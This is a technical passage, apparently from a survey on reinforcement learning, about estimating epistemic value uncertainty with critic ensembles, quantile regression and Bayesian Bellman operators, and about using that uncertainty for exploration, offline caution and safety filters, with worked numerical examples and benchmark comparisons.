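Many model-free agents also train an ensemble of critics and use their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Each critic learns from a target that includes a value for the next state. This value can be the critic's own estimate (independent targets) or a number shared by all the critics, such as the ensemble's mean or minimum (shared targets).

Suppose four critics have each learned from data that match one of the four models in the two-step example. With independent targets, their values for the start are 35, 28, 30 and 24, and the variance is 15.7. With a shared mean, every critic uses 45 for the halfway state, so the values for the start are 31.5 or 27, and the variance is 5.06. The critics still disagree about $\beta$ at the halfway state, but this no longer affects their values for the start. If they also train on the same transitions,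 they agree about $\delta$ too, and the variance falls towards zero although the agent has learned nothing new.

The 5.06 equals the local uncertainty $w$ at the start, so disagreement under shared targets is a sensible local term for a recursion but a poor estimate of the value variance. Disagreement under independent targets estimates the value variance well but is a poor local term, yet QU-SAC uses it in a recursion.

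*Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) compares these choices on a toy dataset of 40 episodes of 30 steps. With independent targets, uncertainty was greater at states from which the policy moves into regions with little data, as it should be. Two shared targets, the minimum and a lower confidence bound, seemed to approximate the lower end of the independent predictions well. On harder benchmarks, neither trained a successful policy, although their code differed from the independent version by only two lines.

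Disagreement between critics can become too small to guide exploration. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (July 2026), Furutanpey and Dustdar trained five critics on two small grid games, intending to reward exploration where the critics disagreed. The variance across critics was only about $10^{-7}$ in one game and $10^{-8}$ in the other, so the reward relied entirely on a bonus based on visit counts. They attribute the collapse in variance to shared targets.

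That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Each critic had its own target network, but they all shared the same transitions, reward and evaluated policy. The measurement also subtracts a baseline policy's value from each critic's output, and the evaluated policy differed from the baseline by only 0.02 to 0.03 in total probability. With two actions, a difference of 0.03 multiplies the variance of a critic's preference between them by about 0.0002. Training for 200,000 or more steps on a grid of 100 cells may also leave little uncertainty, in which case the true value variance would be tiny too.

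### A posterior over Bellman operators

Independent targets solve only part of the problem for model-free methods. In *Bayesian Bellman Operators*, Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson (2021) ask what such a method infers when it is said to have a posterior over values.

If the agent observed complete returns, each one would be a noisy measurement of $Q^\pi(s,a)$, and Bayesian regression on them would give a posterior over values. In practice, most methods bootstrap, which means that they replace the rest of the return with their own current estimate $\hat Q$:

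$$b = r + \gamma \hat Q(s', a')$$

The average of $b$ is $\mathcal{B}[\hat Q](s,a)$, where the Bellman operator $\mathcal{B}$ takes any guess at the values and returns the expected reward plus the discounted guess at the next state. This generally differs from $Q^\pi(s,a)$ unless $\hat Q$ is already correct. Fellows and colleagues therefore conclude that the method infers a posterior over Bellman operators, not over values.

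Suppose that the true probabilities in the two-step example are 0.7 and 0.5, so that the start is worth 35, but the critic wrongly values the halfway state at 60. The targets for the start are then 60 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, with a mean of 42 and a variance of 756. After 10,000 such targets, the regression gives a value of 42 with a standard deviation of 0.27, so the true value is 25 standard deviations away. Later training at the halfway state can correct the 60, but until then the estimated uncertainty at the start does not include any uncertainty about the halfway state's value.

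It is still common to treat bootstrapped targets as observations of the value. *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (2025) treats each target as a Gaussian observation of the Q-value and uses the resulting posterior variance to determine how much the agent explores. This can work well for exploration, but that doesn't make the variance a measure of uncertainty about the value. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) instead builds a posterior over the optimal values themselves. This posterior is harder to compute because the Bellman expectations are generally intractable. With deterministic rewards, an accurate posterior also needs small tolerances, which make sampling less efficient.

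Fellows and colleagues keep bootstrapping but make the posterior depend explicitly on $\hat Q$. They look for a $\hat Q$ that equals the posterior average of the Bellman operator applied to $\hat Q$. They prove that, with enough data, the posterior concentrates on the true Bellman operator, or on the closest one that the networks can represent. Their theory also gives a Bayesian reason for target networks, the slowly updated copies of the critic that stabilise deep reinforcement learning. The target network represents $\hat Q$ and the main critic represents the operator's output, and the two differ until training converges.

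Each member of their practical agent's ensemble has its own critic, target network, exploring policy and random prior, which keeps the members different where data are scarce. They tested the agent on two control tasks, driving a car up a hill and swinging up a pole on a cart, both with rare rewards and a penalty for every action. It solved both on all five seeds. A version that treated $\hat Q$ and the operator's output as the same solved neither, and its uncertainty estimates were unstable and did not shrink properly. But that version also lacked lagging target networks, and deep agents often become unstable without them, so its failure is weak evidence about which posterior is correct.

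The objection has less force against QU-SAC because its inference happens in the dynamics models, which learn from real transitions without bootstrapping. Each critic bootstraps only to solve the Bellman equation of its own model, and any error in the solution is computational, so more training can reduce it.

### Learning the whole distribution of values

The variance describes how widely the value spreads across models but not the shape of the spread. Suppose one policy is worth 30 in 90% of the plausible models and 0 in the rest, and another is worth 24 in 90% and 54 in the rest. Both have a mean of 27 and a variance of 81. An agent that considers only the mean and variance can't tell the two policies apart, though only the first might be worth 0.

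Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a way to learn the full distribution. In any one model the value obeys the Bellman equation, so across the posterior the random value obeys

$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, V(s')$$

where $P$ and $V$ are both random. Distributional reinforcement learning has a similar equation for the return, but it draws one next state, while this one averages over all of them and so removes the noise.

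The *value-distributional Bellman operator* turns this equation into an update. Given a guess at the distribution of values for every state, it draws a model from the posterior, draws next-state values from the guess, and computes the equation's right-hand side. The distribution of the results is the new guess. Luis and colleagues prove that each update shrinks the Wasserstein distance between the guess and the true distribution (how far probability has to move to turn one into the other) to at most $\gamma$ times what it was. Repeated updates therefore converge to the true distribution from any initial guess.

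The proof needs the same two assumptions as the exact recursion, and every episode must also end after finitely many steps. Luis and colleagues also write the equation separately for each state, as a mixture of the next states' distributions. That version differs from the one above, and in the two-step example it would give the return distribution of the mean model, with a variance of 2,069.

### Epistemic quantile regression

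A program can't store an arbitrary distribution, so epistemic quantile regression (EQR) stores $m$ quantiles $q_1(s), \dots, q_m(s)$ for each state. The quantile at level $\tau_i = (2i-1)/2m$ is the number below which the value falls with probability $\tau_i$. EQR repeatedly draws a model $\tilde p$ from the posterior and updates every quantile by

$$q_i(s) \leftarrow q_i(s) + \alpha\Big(\tau_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \mathbb{1}\big[\,r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'}\tilde p(s' \mid s)\,q_j(s') < q_i(s)\,\big]\Big)$$

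where $\alpha$ is a small step size and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The sum computes the fraction of targets below the current quantile. If that fraction is smaller than $\tau_i$, the quantile moves up, and if it is larger, the quantile moves down.

With four quantiles in the two-step example, the estimates for the halfway state settle at 40, 40, 50 and 50. The estimates for the start settle at 24, 28, 30 and 35, which are its values in the four models, and their variance is 15.7.

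This works because only one of the possible next states has an uncertain value. The update combines the $j$-th quantile of every next state, as if their values were all high or all low together across models. In the earlier example of ten coin flips that lead to 1,024 independent prizes, EQR would give a variance of 25 at the start, the same as the older bound, while the true variance is 0.024. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that their theory ignores correlations between the values of successive states.

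They compared EQR's predictions with the true value distributions in small tasks. One task has a parameter that controls how strongly a transition probability correlates with the value of the next state. With no correlation, the errors of all ten quantiles stayed close to zero, whether the posterior had one peak, two peaks or a heavy tail. The error rose steadily with the correlation, though they describe the error as relatively small.

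The other task, a grid of three rooms, has loops. EQR's 100 quantiles matched the true distribution well after one episode of data and after 100. The bias was smallest near the median and largest at the extremes, the quantiles a very cautious agent would use.

A wide posterior makes the errors much worse. In the repeating-state task, EQR effectively draws a new continuation probability at every step, so its variance would be less than a tenth of the true variance, and its average value would also be too low.

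### Quantile critics for continuous tasks

For continuous tasks, Luis and colleagues combined EQR with Soft Actor-Critic. One critic network outputs all the quantiles, so the agent doesn't have to train an ensemble of critics. The policy can maximise any differentiable function of the quantiles, such as the mean plus one standard deviation or the average over the worst tenth of the distribution.

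The critic's target should average over every next state possible under the sampled model, but the program averages over a limited number of samples. Luis and colleagues recommend 25 to 100 samples. With a single sample and an optimistic objective, performance was worse in every task they tried.

The leftover noise can be large. In the two-step example, the true variance at the start is 15.7, but 25 samples per update would give about 77, and 100 samples about 31. Nested simulation has the same bias. More training doesn't remove the bias, because quantile regression reproduces the spread of its targets.

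On 16 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each, the combined algorithm's final score was the best or comparable to the best on 13. After 250 episodes, the average of the middle half of its scores was about 17% higher than that of the next best method, QR-MBPO, although the confidence intervals overlapped. QR-MBPO also learns quantiles, but from targets that use a single next state, so its distribution mixes noise with uncertainty about the model. When Luis and colleagues changed only QR-MBPO's training loss to EQR's, it scored nearly as high as the combined algorithm.

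The last comparison used policies that maximise only the mean, so they didn't use the predicted uncertainty to choose actions. EQR's loss evidently trains better critics whether or not the predicted spread is right. Optimism about uncertain values was essential in the hill-climbing car task, made little difference in tasks with frequent rewards, and helped in some tasks with rare rewards but hurt in others.

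### Tests of calibration

An estimate of value variance is calibrated if the true values fall as far from the predictions as the estimate implies. A single training run on the hill-climbing car gives a partial check, which tests the mean more than the spread. After 5,000 steps, the policy was close to optimal, but the predicted distribution at the initial state lay below the value that the policy achieved in the environment. By 12,000 steps, the mean of this distribution was close to the average of ten real trajectories. In one corner of the state space, the predicted uncertainty never disappeared, probably because each dynamics network smoothed the sudden jump in reward differently.

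The three-room grid is a stronger test because the true distribution of values is available for comparison. This distribution is much harder to obtain for a robot, where the posterior is an ensemble of networks. Even a critic that reproduced the ensemble's values perfectly would be calibrated only if the ensemble were calibrated.

In September 2026, Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared an ordinary ensemble with two epistemic neural networks on a synthetic regression task. Epistemic neural networks take an extra random input and represent epistemic uncertainty by how that input changes the output. The one with a prior built from random features was better calibrated than both the ensemble and the one with an ordinary network as its prior. But a regression task supplies the correct labels directly, whereas a critic has to build its labels from its own predictions at later states. The test therefore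 can't measure how well these methods propagate uncertainty, which Diaz-Bone and colleagues list as a separate practical difficulty.

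## Using value uncertainty to explore and to be cautious

An estimate of value variance changes what an agent does only if the agent uses it to choose actions. The grid agents of Luis and colleagues and their neural-network agent, QU-SAC, both look for the policy

$$\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \bar Q^{\pi} + \lambda\sqrt{\hat U^{\pi}}$$

where $\bar Q$ is the value averaged over the posterior, $\hat U$ is the estimated value variance and $\lambda$ is the risk parameter. The same program explores if $\lambda$ is positive and plays safe if $\lambda$ is negative.

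### What the sign of λ does

Suppose an agent can choose between three games. The first is a lottery with a known value of 28. The second is the two-step task, with a mean value of 29.25 and a standard deviation of 3.96. The third is a game the agent has hardly played, with a mean value of 27 and a standard deviation of 8. The objective scores them as follows:

| | λ = −1 | λ = 0 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
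| Known lottery | **28** | 28 | 28 |
| Two-step task | 25.3 | **29.25** | 33.2 |
| Unfamiliar game | 19 | 27 | **35** |

The agent's choice of game depends on $\lambda$, and it chooses the two-step task for any $\lambda$ between about −0.32 and 0.56. If its beliefs about each game's value are roughly normal, it ranks the games by the 84th percentile of their possible values when $\lambda = 1$ and by the 16th when $\lambda = -1$.

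The right sign depends on what happens after a mistake. An agent that keeps interacting with its environment will find out if the unfamiliar game is worth only 19 and stop playing it. If the game is worth 35, the agent gains on every later episode. An offline learner can't correct its mistake this way, so it repeats the mistake for as long as someone uses the policy.

Zhou and colleagues had already combined the two signs in POMBU in 2019. When POMBU collects data, it adds a multiple of the estimated standard deviation to the estimated advantage of each action. When it improves its main policy, it tries to make it likely that the new policy beats the old one, which leads to the penalty

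$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h \Big|\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_h \mid s_h)} - 1\Big|\sqrt{D_h}\Big]$$

where $D_h$ is the estimated value variance at step $h$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Doubling the probability of an action whose value has a standard deviation of 4 costs $4\alpha$ at that step. Leaving the probability unchanged costs nothing, however uncertain the value. QU-SAC with a negative $\lambda$ would mark that action down even if the old policy already took it.

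### Exploring towards noise

A positive $\lambda$ works only if the standard deviation leaves out the noise in the returns, because noise doesn't shrink with experience.

*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si et al., 2025) tests this on a bandit, a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses among the same options. Here the options are five buttons. The best one gives a reward of 1 with probability $p + 0.1$, and each of the others does so with probability $p - 0.1$. The agent presses the button with the highest estimated reward plus $\alpha$ times a variance. The estimates come from a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, which predicts the next reward from the record of past presses.

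The researchers split the variance of each prediction by adding an imagined observation to the data and measuring the average variance that remained. This remaining variance is an upper limit on the noise, and the rest of the original variance is epistemic. One agent used the epistemic variance and the other used the total.

A button that pays with probability $q$ has noise variance $q(1-q)$, which is largest at one half. So if $p$ is above one half, the best button is also the least noisy. Suppose an agent that uses total variance already knows every probability exactly. With $\alpha = 5$, it would score the buttons like this:

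| Base rate $p$ | Best button | Other buttons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 + 5 × 0.24 = 1.80 | 0.4 + 5 × 0.24 = 1.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 + 5 × 0.21 = 1.75 | 0.5 + 5 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 + 5 × 0.16 = 1.60 | 0.6 + 5 × 0.24 = 1.80 |

At $p = 0.7$ the agent would press a worse button forever, even though it had nothing left to learn. If the bonuses were based on epistemic variance, they would all be zero and the agent would press the best button.

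The experiment mostly agrees. Regret here is the average reward lost per press, so 0.2 means that the agent never pressed the best button. The last column gives the share of runs in which the total-variance agent never pressed the best button in the second half:

| $p$ | $\alpha$ | Regret, total variance | Regret, epistemic variance | Stuck runs, total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.035 | 0.068 | 10% |
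| 0.6 | 5 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.076 | 0.050 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.151 | 0.092 | 70% |

None of the epistemic agent's runs got stuck in any of the six settings that Jayasekera and colleagues tried. Its regret in the worst 30% of runs was lower in all six settings, and its mean regret was lower in four. The spread between runs was large.

Noise-seeking can't explain every stuck run. At $p = 0.5$ all five buttons are equally noisy, yet the total-variance agent got stuck in 30% of runs with $\alpha = 2$ and 70% with $\alpha = 5$. Total variance also hardly depends on how often the agent has tried a button. If the best button gives no reward on its first few presses, its estimated value drops, and the bonus doesn't grow to bring the agent back. Epistemic variance stays high for buttons the agent has rarely tried, so the agent returns to them.

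The language model adds little to this. In five of the six settings, UCB1, a classic rule whose bonus depends only on how often the agent has tried each button, had lower regret in its worst runs than the epistemic agent did.

### Mixing uncertainty into the reward

An agent can also use epistemic uncertainty without estimating the variance of any value, by changing the reward at each step and then planning as usual. The common version adds a bonus to the estimated reward. *EUBRL* (December 2025) proposes a weighted average instead:

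$$r^{\text{EUBRL}} = (1 - P_U)\,\bar r + P_U\,\mathcal{E}, \qquad P_U = \frac{\mathcal{E}}{\mathcal{E}_{\max}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the posterior mean reward. The uncertainty $\mathcal{E}$ is a scaling factor $\eta$ times the sum of two square roots, one of the epistemic uncertainty about the next state and one of that about the reward. $\mathcal{E}_{\max}$ is its largest value, usually fixed by the prior. The agent solves the mean model with this reward, acts, updates its posterior and solves again.

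The weighted average makes the agent rely less on early reward estimates, which are unreliable. Suppose the largest uncertainty is 1, and two barely tried actions both have an uncertainty of 0.8. One was lucky and has an estimated reward of 0.9, while the other has 0.1. With a plain bonus they score 1.7 and 0.9, so the lucky draw gives the first action a large advantage. With the weighted average they score 0.82 and 0.66, a much smaller gap. Once the uncertainty of both actions has fallen to 0.1, they score 0.82 and 0.10, because the average now depends mostly on the estimated rewards.

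The formula equals $\bar r + P_U(\mathcal{E} - \bar r)$, so it raises the reward only where the uncertainty exceeds the estimated reward, and lowers it elsewhere. This means $\eta$ has to be large enough to keep the agent optimistic during its first visits. The proofs use such a value and rely on quasi-optimism, a condition that allows the agent to be slightly too pessimistic.

Let $K = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly how many steps ahead the discount factor lets the agent look. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps, with rewards of bounded size, the total regret grows no faster, apart from logarithms, than

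$$K^{1.5}\sqrt{SAT} + K^2 S^2 A$$

No algorithm can improve on the first term except by logarithms, and that term dominates once $T$ is at least $K S^3 A$. A second theorem covers sample complexity, the number of steps at which the agent's policy is more than $\epsilon$ worse than the best one. Again apart from logarithms, this number grows no faster than

$$K^3\,\frac{SA}{\epsilon^2} + K^2\,\frac{S^2A}{\epsilon}$$

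This also matches the best possible rate when $\epsilon$ is small. According to *EUBRL*, it is the first such result for an agent that learns from one continuing stream of experience with discounted rewards and can't query a simulator at any state it chooses.

These guarantees hold for long runs. With two actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, the regret bound reaches the best possible rate after 25,000 steps for five states and about 13 billion steps for 400 states.

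The prior matters too. A Dirichlet prior for transitions combined with a normal prior for rewards of known precision satisfies the theorems. If the prior is wrong but has low uncertainty, the agent may never recover. The paper constructs a two-option bandit with such a prior, which ranks the options wrongly, so the agent is likely to keep choosing the worse one. The normal-gamma prior also estimates the noise in the rewards. In a deterministic environment, the estimated noise can drop to zero, which makes the epistemic uncertainty zero as well, and quasi-optimism then fails. The experiments still use this prior because it adapts better when environments differ in how noisy they are.

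The first experiment uses Chain, a noisy task with five states. Over 1,000 steps and 500 seeds, EUBRL's average return was 3,473, with a standard error of 16. The variance-based bonus from 2012 did about as well, at 3,465. Posterior sampling reached 3,158, and planning in the mean model without a bonus reached 3,078.

The gaps were larger on harder tasks. Most methods solved the deterministic version of DeepSea, the grid with one distant reward, although posterior sampling performed poorly on larger grids. With noisy rewards and random transitions added, only EUBRL with a more exploratory prior solved the task on every run.

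In another task, LazyChain, the agent starts in the middle of a line and receives a penalty of 1 for each move but none for standing still, which encourages it to do nothing. The reward at the left end exactly cancels the penalties for getting there, and only the right end gives a net gain. EUBRL needed fewer steps than the other methods and scaled better as the line grew. A version that measured uncertainty by mutual information instead of variance took slightly more steps but succeeded most often.

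### Sparse rewards with neural networks

Luis and colleagues tested QU-SAC's exploration on six simulated control tasks with rare rewards. They subtracted a small penalty from the reward, proportional to the square of the action's size. Until the agent finds the reward, it receives only this penalty, so it learns to stay still.

Each method trained for 500 episodes (500,000 steps) with five seeds. The comparison included an agent that maximised only the mean value and one that used the raw disagreement between critics. QU-SAC, which passes that disagreement backwards through a further recursion, outperformed the others on four of the six tasks and was best overall.

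The clearest case is pendulum swing-up, where agents that maximised the mean never explored enough to see the reward. Raw disagreement between critics helped on some seeds, whereas QU-SAC worked consistently. The last two agents compute their critics' disagreement in the same way, so this supports Luis and colleagues' argument for the recursion. However, five seeds is a small sample for a task that each run either solves or fails.

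### Why policies exploit gaps in a dataset

In offline RL, the danger is overestimation. Suppose a state has ten actions, all truly worth 30, and the dataset covers only one of them well. For the other nine, the critic can only extrapolate, and its errors are independent with a standard deviation of 4. The highest of the nine estimates will average about 36, so the policy will pick that action and its return will be about 6 lower than estimated.

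An online agent would try the action, earn 30 and correct its critic, but an offline learner can't try it. The error then spreads, because the inflated estimate of 36 becomes a training target for every state that leads to this one.

A large enough penalty on uncertainty can prevent this. With $\lambda = -1$, the nine estimates drop by 4 and the highest still averages 32, so the policy usually picks an untested action. With $\lambda = -2$, that average falls to 28, and the policy usually picks the familiar action. The penalty has to be larger when there are more untested actions.

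An agent can use a learned dynamics model to simulate actions missing from the data, but the model has the same gaps, so the agent can still fall into model exploitation.

### What each penalty measures

MOPO, introduced by Tianhe Yu and colleagues in 2020, trains the agent in a learned model but subtracts from each reward a penalty proportional to the largest noise standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts. This penalty is nominally aleatoric. MOReL, introduced the same year by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, instead uses the largest difference between two members' mean predictions, which is an epistemic measure.

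The three-member ensemble used earlier has predicted means of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.7 and noise variances of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15. Changing one part at a time separates the two measures:

| Ensemble | MOPO's measure | MOReL's measure |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Same noise, but the members agree | 0.45 | 0 |
| Same means, but noise variance 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

MOPO would unnecessarily penalise the agent in a noisy environment that the model has learned well. It would hardly penalise the agent when the ensemble members disagree but each predicts low variance.

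Using predicted noise as a sign of model error can still work on the usual benchmarks, because the simulated robots there have deterministic physics, so any noise a network predicts mostly reflects its own errors. Those errors tend to be larger where data are scarce, and noise estimates in other experiments also responded to unfamiliar inputs.

Neither measure depends on rewards, so a disagreement of 0.7 metres about where the robot will land gets the same penalty on flat ground as at the edge of a cliff. CBOP, by Jihwan Jeong and colleagues (2023), avoids this by inferring an approximate posterior over the value from several bootstrapped estimates of the return. QU-SAC also measures uncertainty in units of value, and uses a negative $\lambda$ to penalise it. For offline training, Luis and colleagues changed only the settings and the data, drawing half of each batch from the real dataset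 and half from simulation.

Other methods are cautious without estimating uncertainty. RAMBO, by Marc Rigter and colleagues (2022), trains the dynamics model to lower the current policy's estimated value while still fitting the data.

### Scores on D4RL

D4RL is the standard collection of offline datasets. Its scores are normalised so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Luis and colleagues compared methods on 12 of its datasets, which cover three simulated robots (a half-cheetah, a hopper and a walker). For each robot there is data from a random policy, a mediocre one, the mediocre one's training history, and a mixture of mediocre and expert behaviour. Their table shows the state of the field around 2024:

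| Method | Average score | Average of the middle half |
|---|---|---|
| CBOP | 79.3 | 89.3 |
| QU-SAC | 70.2 | 77.1 |
| RAMBO | 68.7 | 78.0 |
| COMBO | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| MOPO, reimplemented by Luis and colleagues | 66.8 | 72.5 |
| MOPO, original | 49.4 | 52.6 |

COMBO is another method that needs no uncertainty estimate. CBOP had the highest score on six of the 12 datasets, and QU-SAC on two.

Reimplementing MOPO raised its average by 17.4 points, which is more than the gap between the new version and CBOP. Some of the differences between methods may therefore come more from implementation than from the choice of penalty. The order of QU-SAC and RAMBO also depends on the choice of average. The ranking is weak evidence that better estimates of value variance lead to better offline policies, although the two methods that measure uncertainty in values had the highest plain averages.

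QU-SAC's score also relies on a second kind of caution, because the version in the table trains two critics for each dynamics model and uses the lower prediction. With a single critic per model, QU-SAC beat the other variance estimates by a wide margin on the hopper datasets. Adding the second critic mostly made QU-SAC more stable but substantially improved the results of most other estimates.

### Whether offline agents need a penalty

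Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the usual explanation for these penalties, which is that they guard against errors in the model. If that is right, an agent with a perfect model shouldn't need a penalty. When they replaced the learned dynamics with the true dynamics and changed nothing else, penalties based on the model's uncertainty became zero, and the agents failed completely on most of the datasets.

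Their explanation starts from the short rollouts that these methods use. Suppose that the dataset covers positions 0 to 10 on a line, and that each rollout lasts five steps and moves at most one position per step. The agent can reach position 15, but only on the last step. The value of position 15 serves as a target for position 14, but no rollout continues from position 15, so the agent never updates its value. If the critic estimates that value as 50 when it is really 10, no update corrects the error, and the policy learns to move toward position 15. The raised values also shift the network's estimates for other positions, and for position 15 itself, so the values can grow without limit.

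On one walker dataset, the values grew exponentially during training. Errors in the predicted rewards could explain this only if those rewards were around $10^8$, but the rewards the agent sampled stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true ones. In a small constructed environment, Sims and colleagues fixed the failure by correcting the values only at these "edge-of-reach" states. They conclude that earlier penalties worked mainly because they happened to keep the agent away from such states. Their own method, RAVL, instead makes the critics' value estimates cautious, and it still works when the model is perfect.

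The experiment didn't include QU-SAC, whose penalty wouldn't necessarily disappear with a perfect model. Its critics can disagree about the value of position 15 because none of them has learned it. That disagreement would be useful, but it would not be value variance, which is zero when the agent knows the dynamics and rewards exactly.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) drops the penalty. Its agent, NEUBAY, maximises the value averaged over the posterior, so its $\lambda$ is effectively zero. The policy also remembers the episode so far, which lets it learn during deployment.

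They illustrate the idea with two slot machines and 100 plays. The dataset covers only the first machine, which pays 1 with probability 0.5. A large enough penalty for uncertainty makes the agent play the first machine every time and earn about 50 in total. Another agent tries the second machine ten times and then plays the better one. If the second machine pays 1 with probability 0.2, this agent earns about 47, which is 3 less than the cautious agent. If the probability is 0.8, it earns about 80, which is 30 more.

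In theory, $\lambda = 0$ should be enough for the best average result. If the agent's estimates were true posterior means, the highest one would not be biased upwards, and the problem of the ten actions would not arise. Real critics don't produce posterior means at untested actions, so NEUBAY needs another way to control their estimates there.

NEUBAY uses long rollouts. The critic's value estimate at the end of a rollout of $H$ steps has weight $\gamma^H$ in the estimated value at the start. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 40 in the critic's estimate contributes 38 after five steps, 21 after 64 and about 0.2 after 512. NEUBAY routinely plans 64 to 512 steps ahead, and versions with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values. Long rollouts accumulate model errors, so NEUBAY ends a rollout when the ensemble members disagree too much. It therefore still depends on epistemic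 uncertainty, but only to decide how long a rollout should be.

NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading cautious methods on 33 datasets from D4RL and a similar benchmark, NeoRL, and had the best score on seven of them. On the more realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data that covered a moderate range of behaviour. As of 2026, penalising uncertainty is one workable choice among several.

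These benchmarks measure average return in a simulator, where a bad first attempt does little harm. In a hospital or a power plant, a loss like the 3 from trying the second machine could be serious, and average scores can't show whether a negative $\lambda$ is worth the return it gives up there.

### Avoiding uncertain regions during training

An agent may also need to be cautious while it is still learning. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Dyna-SAuR, which treats uncertainty as a constraint rather than a penalty. It trains one policy to perform the task and another, the safety filter, to override the first. The filter treats entering a region where the model is uncertain as a failure, just like falling over. Dyna-SAuR identifies these regions using the information loss from Infoprop, the method for long rollouts.

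The filter blocks part of the range of actions. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing left or right, the action is a force between −1 and 1. The filter might allow only forces of at least 0.5. If the control policy proposes −0.2, the filter replaces it with 0.5, the nearest allowed force, and subtracts the difference of 0.7 from the control policy's reward.

Dyna-SAuR repeats three steps. First, it fits the dynamics model to all the data collected so far. Second, it trains the filter entirely in simulation, with a reward of 1 for each step in the region that is safe and where the model is certain, and a penalty of 100 for leaving it. Third, it trains the control policy with the filter switched on, partly in the real environment. The new data enlarge the region where the model is certain, so the next filter can be less strict.

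The filter's discount factor is 0.99, so its value can be at most 100, and a value of 90 means that its expected time to failure is at least 298 steps.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two tasks, with ten seeds each. In their version of CartPole, the cart has to reach a goal at 4.1, close to the end of the track at 4.8, without tipping the pole. Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per seed. The other task was a simulated two-legged walker that must not fall or jump too high. On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of three other methods: two established methods for safe learning, and Infoprop without any safety mechanism. Its return was higher than those of the two safe-learning methods on CartPole and about equal to the better of the two on the walker. Infoprop had higher returns than Dyna-SAuR throughout.

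The failure counts leave out failures during the initial data collection. Dyna-SAuR starts with 30,000 steps for CartPole and four million for the walker, which the researchers collected without safety constraints. The comparison is fair because they gave the other methods the same number of steps before counting. Still, the walker did not learn safely from scratch, and on a real robot, collecting those four million steps might be the most dangerous part of training.

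In one CartPole run, the model's one-step error was below 0.01 for every state and action that the researchers checked inside the certain region. The accurate region was considerably larger, so the filter was stricter than necessary. On the walker, the return stopped improving, and Eisele and colleagues suspect that the certain region grows too slowly when the state has many dimensions. Frauenknecht and colleagues also note that the filter offers no rigorous guarantee, because it learns from sampled rollouts.

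Unlike the $\lambda$ objective, this boundary doesn't depend on value variance, so Dyna-SAuR forbids an uncertain transition even if every possible outcome would be equally good. This is too cautious if the aim is a high return, but sensible if an unforeseen outcome might break the robot.

### Why a tight estimate won in grids and a loose one with networks

On the two grids, the exact recursion led to less regret than the looser bound of Zhou and colleagues. With neural networks, QU-SAC's estimate worked best, although it is even looser than that bound. At the start of the two-step example, it gives 31.9, while the true variance is 15.7.

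In a grid, the agent can solve each sampled model exactly, so the variance estimate doesn't have to make up for other errors. Any excess variance makes the agent return to places it already understands, which directly increases regret.

A larger estimate can hide other problems in a neural-network agent. Local terms of about 0.001 were too small for a network to learn well. Critics can agree long before they are right, and their disagreement then understates the value variance. If disagreement is several times too small, a recursion that inflates it several times may be closer to the truth than an exact one. Offline, the penalty must also cover errors in the critics themselves, even when the value variance is zero, as the test by Sims and colleagues shows.

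The way the overestimate varies across states may also help exploration. In the ten-step corridor with an uncertain prize, QU-SAC's variance estimate is ten times too large at the entrance, so an agent there gets a bonus about three times too large for heading towards the prize. When the only reward is many steps away, the larger bonus usefully encourages the agent to seek it.

But a looser estimate also changes the effective $\lambda$. At the start of the two-step example, QU-SAC's standard deviation is 5.6 instead of 4.0, so $\lambda = 1$ with QU-SAC's estimate has the same effect as $\lambda = 1.4$ with the true one. Raw disagreement might have done just as well on the pendulum with a larger bonus. Offline, a second critic per model helped most of the other estimates on the hopper datasets much more than it helped QU-SAC. This suggests that those agents needed more caution, but not necessarily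 from QU-SAC's estimate. Tuning $\lambda$ separately for each estimator would show how much of QU-SAC's advantage comes from the size of its estimate and how much from the recursion.

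## Which risk-aware objectives can be solved by dynamic programming

Luis and colleagues score a policy by its average value plus λ standard deviations of the value across models. This is one of many *risk measures*, which are rules that turn a distribution into a single score. Scoring every policy is rarely possible, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Dynamic programming avoids scoring them all by solving a Bellman equation one step at a time. It finds the policy with the highest average return in a known environment, but over uncertain models it works for very few risk measures.

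### Risk measures over models

In the two-step example, the value is 24, 28, 30 or 35, with equal probability. Common risk measures score it as follows:

| Risk measure | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Lowest possible value | 24 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | | 25.3 |
| Conditional value at risk | Average of the worst half | 26 |
| Percentile (value at risk) | Highest number that the value reaches with probability 75% | 28 |
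| Entropic, with θ = −0.1 | $\frac{1}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{\theta V}]$ | 28.5 |
| Mean | | 29.25 |
| Best case | Highest possible value | 35 |

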